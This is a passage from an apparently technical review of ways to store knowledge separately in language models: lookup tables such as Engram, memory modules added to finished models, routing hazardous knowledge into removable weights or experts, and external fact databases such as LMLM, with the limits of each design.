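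None of these experiments tested separation by swapping in a different table and checking whether it worked with the rest of the network frozen. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes Engram as explicit memory, which has its own means of storing or fetching information, but also as offline memory, which changes only during training. A replacement table would need rows in the format that W_K, W_V and the later layers had learned to use. Garcia and colleagues could enforce such a format for their synthetic books and authors, but nobody has a list of what the rows in a language model's table should contain.

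### Tables that models ignore or misuse

A model can also learn to work without its table. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two language models trained on about a trillion tokens, the larger with 10.2 billion parameters and an additional table of 1.77 billion. By the end of initial training, the gates had almost closed, with average values between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the table from the finished larger model lowered its loss by less than 0.001, so all the facts the model had learned were in its other weights.

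Vollmer blames two features of the design. The layers before the table already combined neighbouring tokens, which made the lookup redundant, and each table had only about 1.7 million rows, so collisions made the lookup noisy. Vollmer tested neither explanation, and Lin's results cast some doubt on the second. The gate may also matter, since Engram's gate compares the context with the fetched row, while the gate in Vollmer's models doesn't take the row as input. It could learn where in a text a lookup tends to help, but not whether a particular entry fits. It also had an adjustable offset that made it easy to close everywhere.

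Even when a model uses its table, its answers may not improve. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (Bi, Chen et al., August 2026) added Engram modules to Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B and tested them on biology laboratory protocols and chemistry problems about molecules. With the memory, scores rose by about two points on biology questions where the original model gave inconsistent answers, but fell by about four on the corresponding chemistry questions. Scores rose by 4.7 points on chemistry problems where the original model's reasoning contained errors.

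Results also varied with the task and the model. With the memory, Qwen3 8B ordered a protocol's steps exactly right 43% of the time, up from 39%, but was no better at answering questions about protocols. Qwen2.5 7B improved on those questions from 46% to 53%, but its accuracy on one kind of question about molecules fell from 63% to 56%. The best layer for the memory differed between tasks, and results on one task were best without the memory. Bi and colleagues got better results by using rules based on features of each question to decide whether to use the memory, but they had to tune the rules separately for every task and model.

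These results come from a memory attached to finished models and trained on tens of thousands of examples, so they may not apply to a table that has been part of a model from the start. They do show that a separate memory can harm an operation by supplying the wrong output, even though keeping facts in their own parameters protects the operation from edits to those parameters.

### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

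In Engram, training determines what goes into the table. Other methods force certain knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, into chosen weights so that developers can delete it later. In the basic method, developers divide the network's weights into a permanent group and a removable group before training. Training on texts that contain the unwanted knowledge updates only the removable group, which the developers set to zero at the end.

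*Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested a version of this for text that a model sees repeatedly and is therefore likely to memorise. It split the MLP neurons in every layer into two groups. Repeated passages changed only the weights of the memorisation neurons, and all other text changed only those of the generalisation neurons. The resulting model performed worse than an ordinary one even with all its neurons in place. Removing the memorisation neurons raised the loss on new text, and this increase grew as training went on.

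This method kept the repeated passages from directly changing the generalisation neurons, but the two groups of neurons did not become independent. One likely reason is that both groups were active on every text, so the generalisation neurons could come to rely on the other group's output as they learned to predict text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a design that should reduce this dependence. Texts with the unwanted knowledge update only the removable weights, as before, but the model processes ordinary texts with those weights set to zero, so the rest of the network has to learn to work without them. Gradient routing, an earlier method, stops the training signal at certain activations, which also disturbs the updates of other weights and still lets some of the knowledge into the weights that lead out of the MLP layer. The newer design avoids both problems by blocking the updates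 to chosen weights directly. One drawback is that the removable weights can't contribute to anything the finished model does.

Moving knowledge that a model already has is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts this by adding removable experts to a trained mixture-of-experts model. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, after the new experts were removed. Guessing would score about 25%. Masking can keep new knowledge out of the original experts, but it doesn't remove the knowledge they already contain.

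The full method adds two mechanisms. One switches the removable experts off for general text, and the other trains the router to send general and hazardous text to different experts. Together they left less hazardous knowledge behind than either did alone. But the weights that were supposed to be free of that knowledge still accounted for between 30.5 and 36.6 points of the score on biology questions, and the method needed a separate cleanup step to remove what remained.

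### Facts in a database

Developers can also store facts outside the network. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes LMLM, a model that learns to query a database. GPT-4o marked facts about particular entities in a sample of text, and a smaller model trained on those annotations marked the rest. The database stores these facts, and the training text contains an explicit lookup call wherever one is needed. The model thus learns when to query the database and what to look up, and the database returns the answer.

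During training, LMLM reached a lower perplexity than a comparable model without the database. Some improvement is expected, since a date of birth is nearly impossible to predict but easy to copy. Perplexity also does not measure how many facts the network has learned. The weights can still memorise a fact if training rewards the model for predicting the returned answers, or if the annotator misses some mentions of that fact. Testing for this would require disconnecting the database and asking the same questions, as Cheng and colleagues did with their table.

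This design comes closest to separation by replacement. The database holds text, which the network processes like any other input, so someone can change the name of John Lennon's spouse in one place without knowing anything about the weights. A two-hop question needs two queries, and the second can use the name that the first returned, which avoids the problem of facts stored in layers that are too early. But each query takes time, and the model can only look up the facts it queries for. If its weights also contain the old fact, the two sources may conflict, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

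### Choosing what counts as knowledge

Each of these designs has a different rule for what belongs in the store. Engram can look up anything that depends on the last two or three tokens, which includes "By the way" but excludes a fact that becomes relevant only after several sentences. *Memorization Sinks* separates text by repetition, so a widely quoted proof would go to the memorisation neurons and a fact mentioned once to the others. The methods for removing hazardous knowledge rely on labelled documents, which also contain grammar and general biology. LMLM relies on an annotator that looks for facts about entities and may miss knowledge such as which materials conduct electricity.

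A wrong choice is difficult to correct later. A labelled document on viruses may also teach the model how to read a graph, and that skill may end up in the weights marked for deletion. If an unlabelled document mentions a dangerous procedure, the weights the developers keep may store it. Arithmetic is hard to classify under any rule because a model could either store 7 × 8 = 56 as an entry or work it out. If the entry is in the table, the rest of the network is less likely to learn to multiply, so the developers' choice of what the network can look up would also determine what it can calculate.
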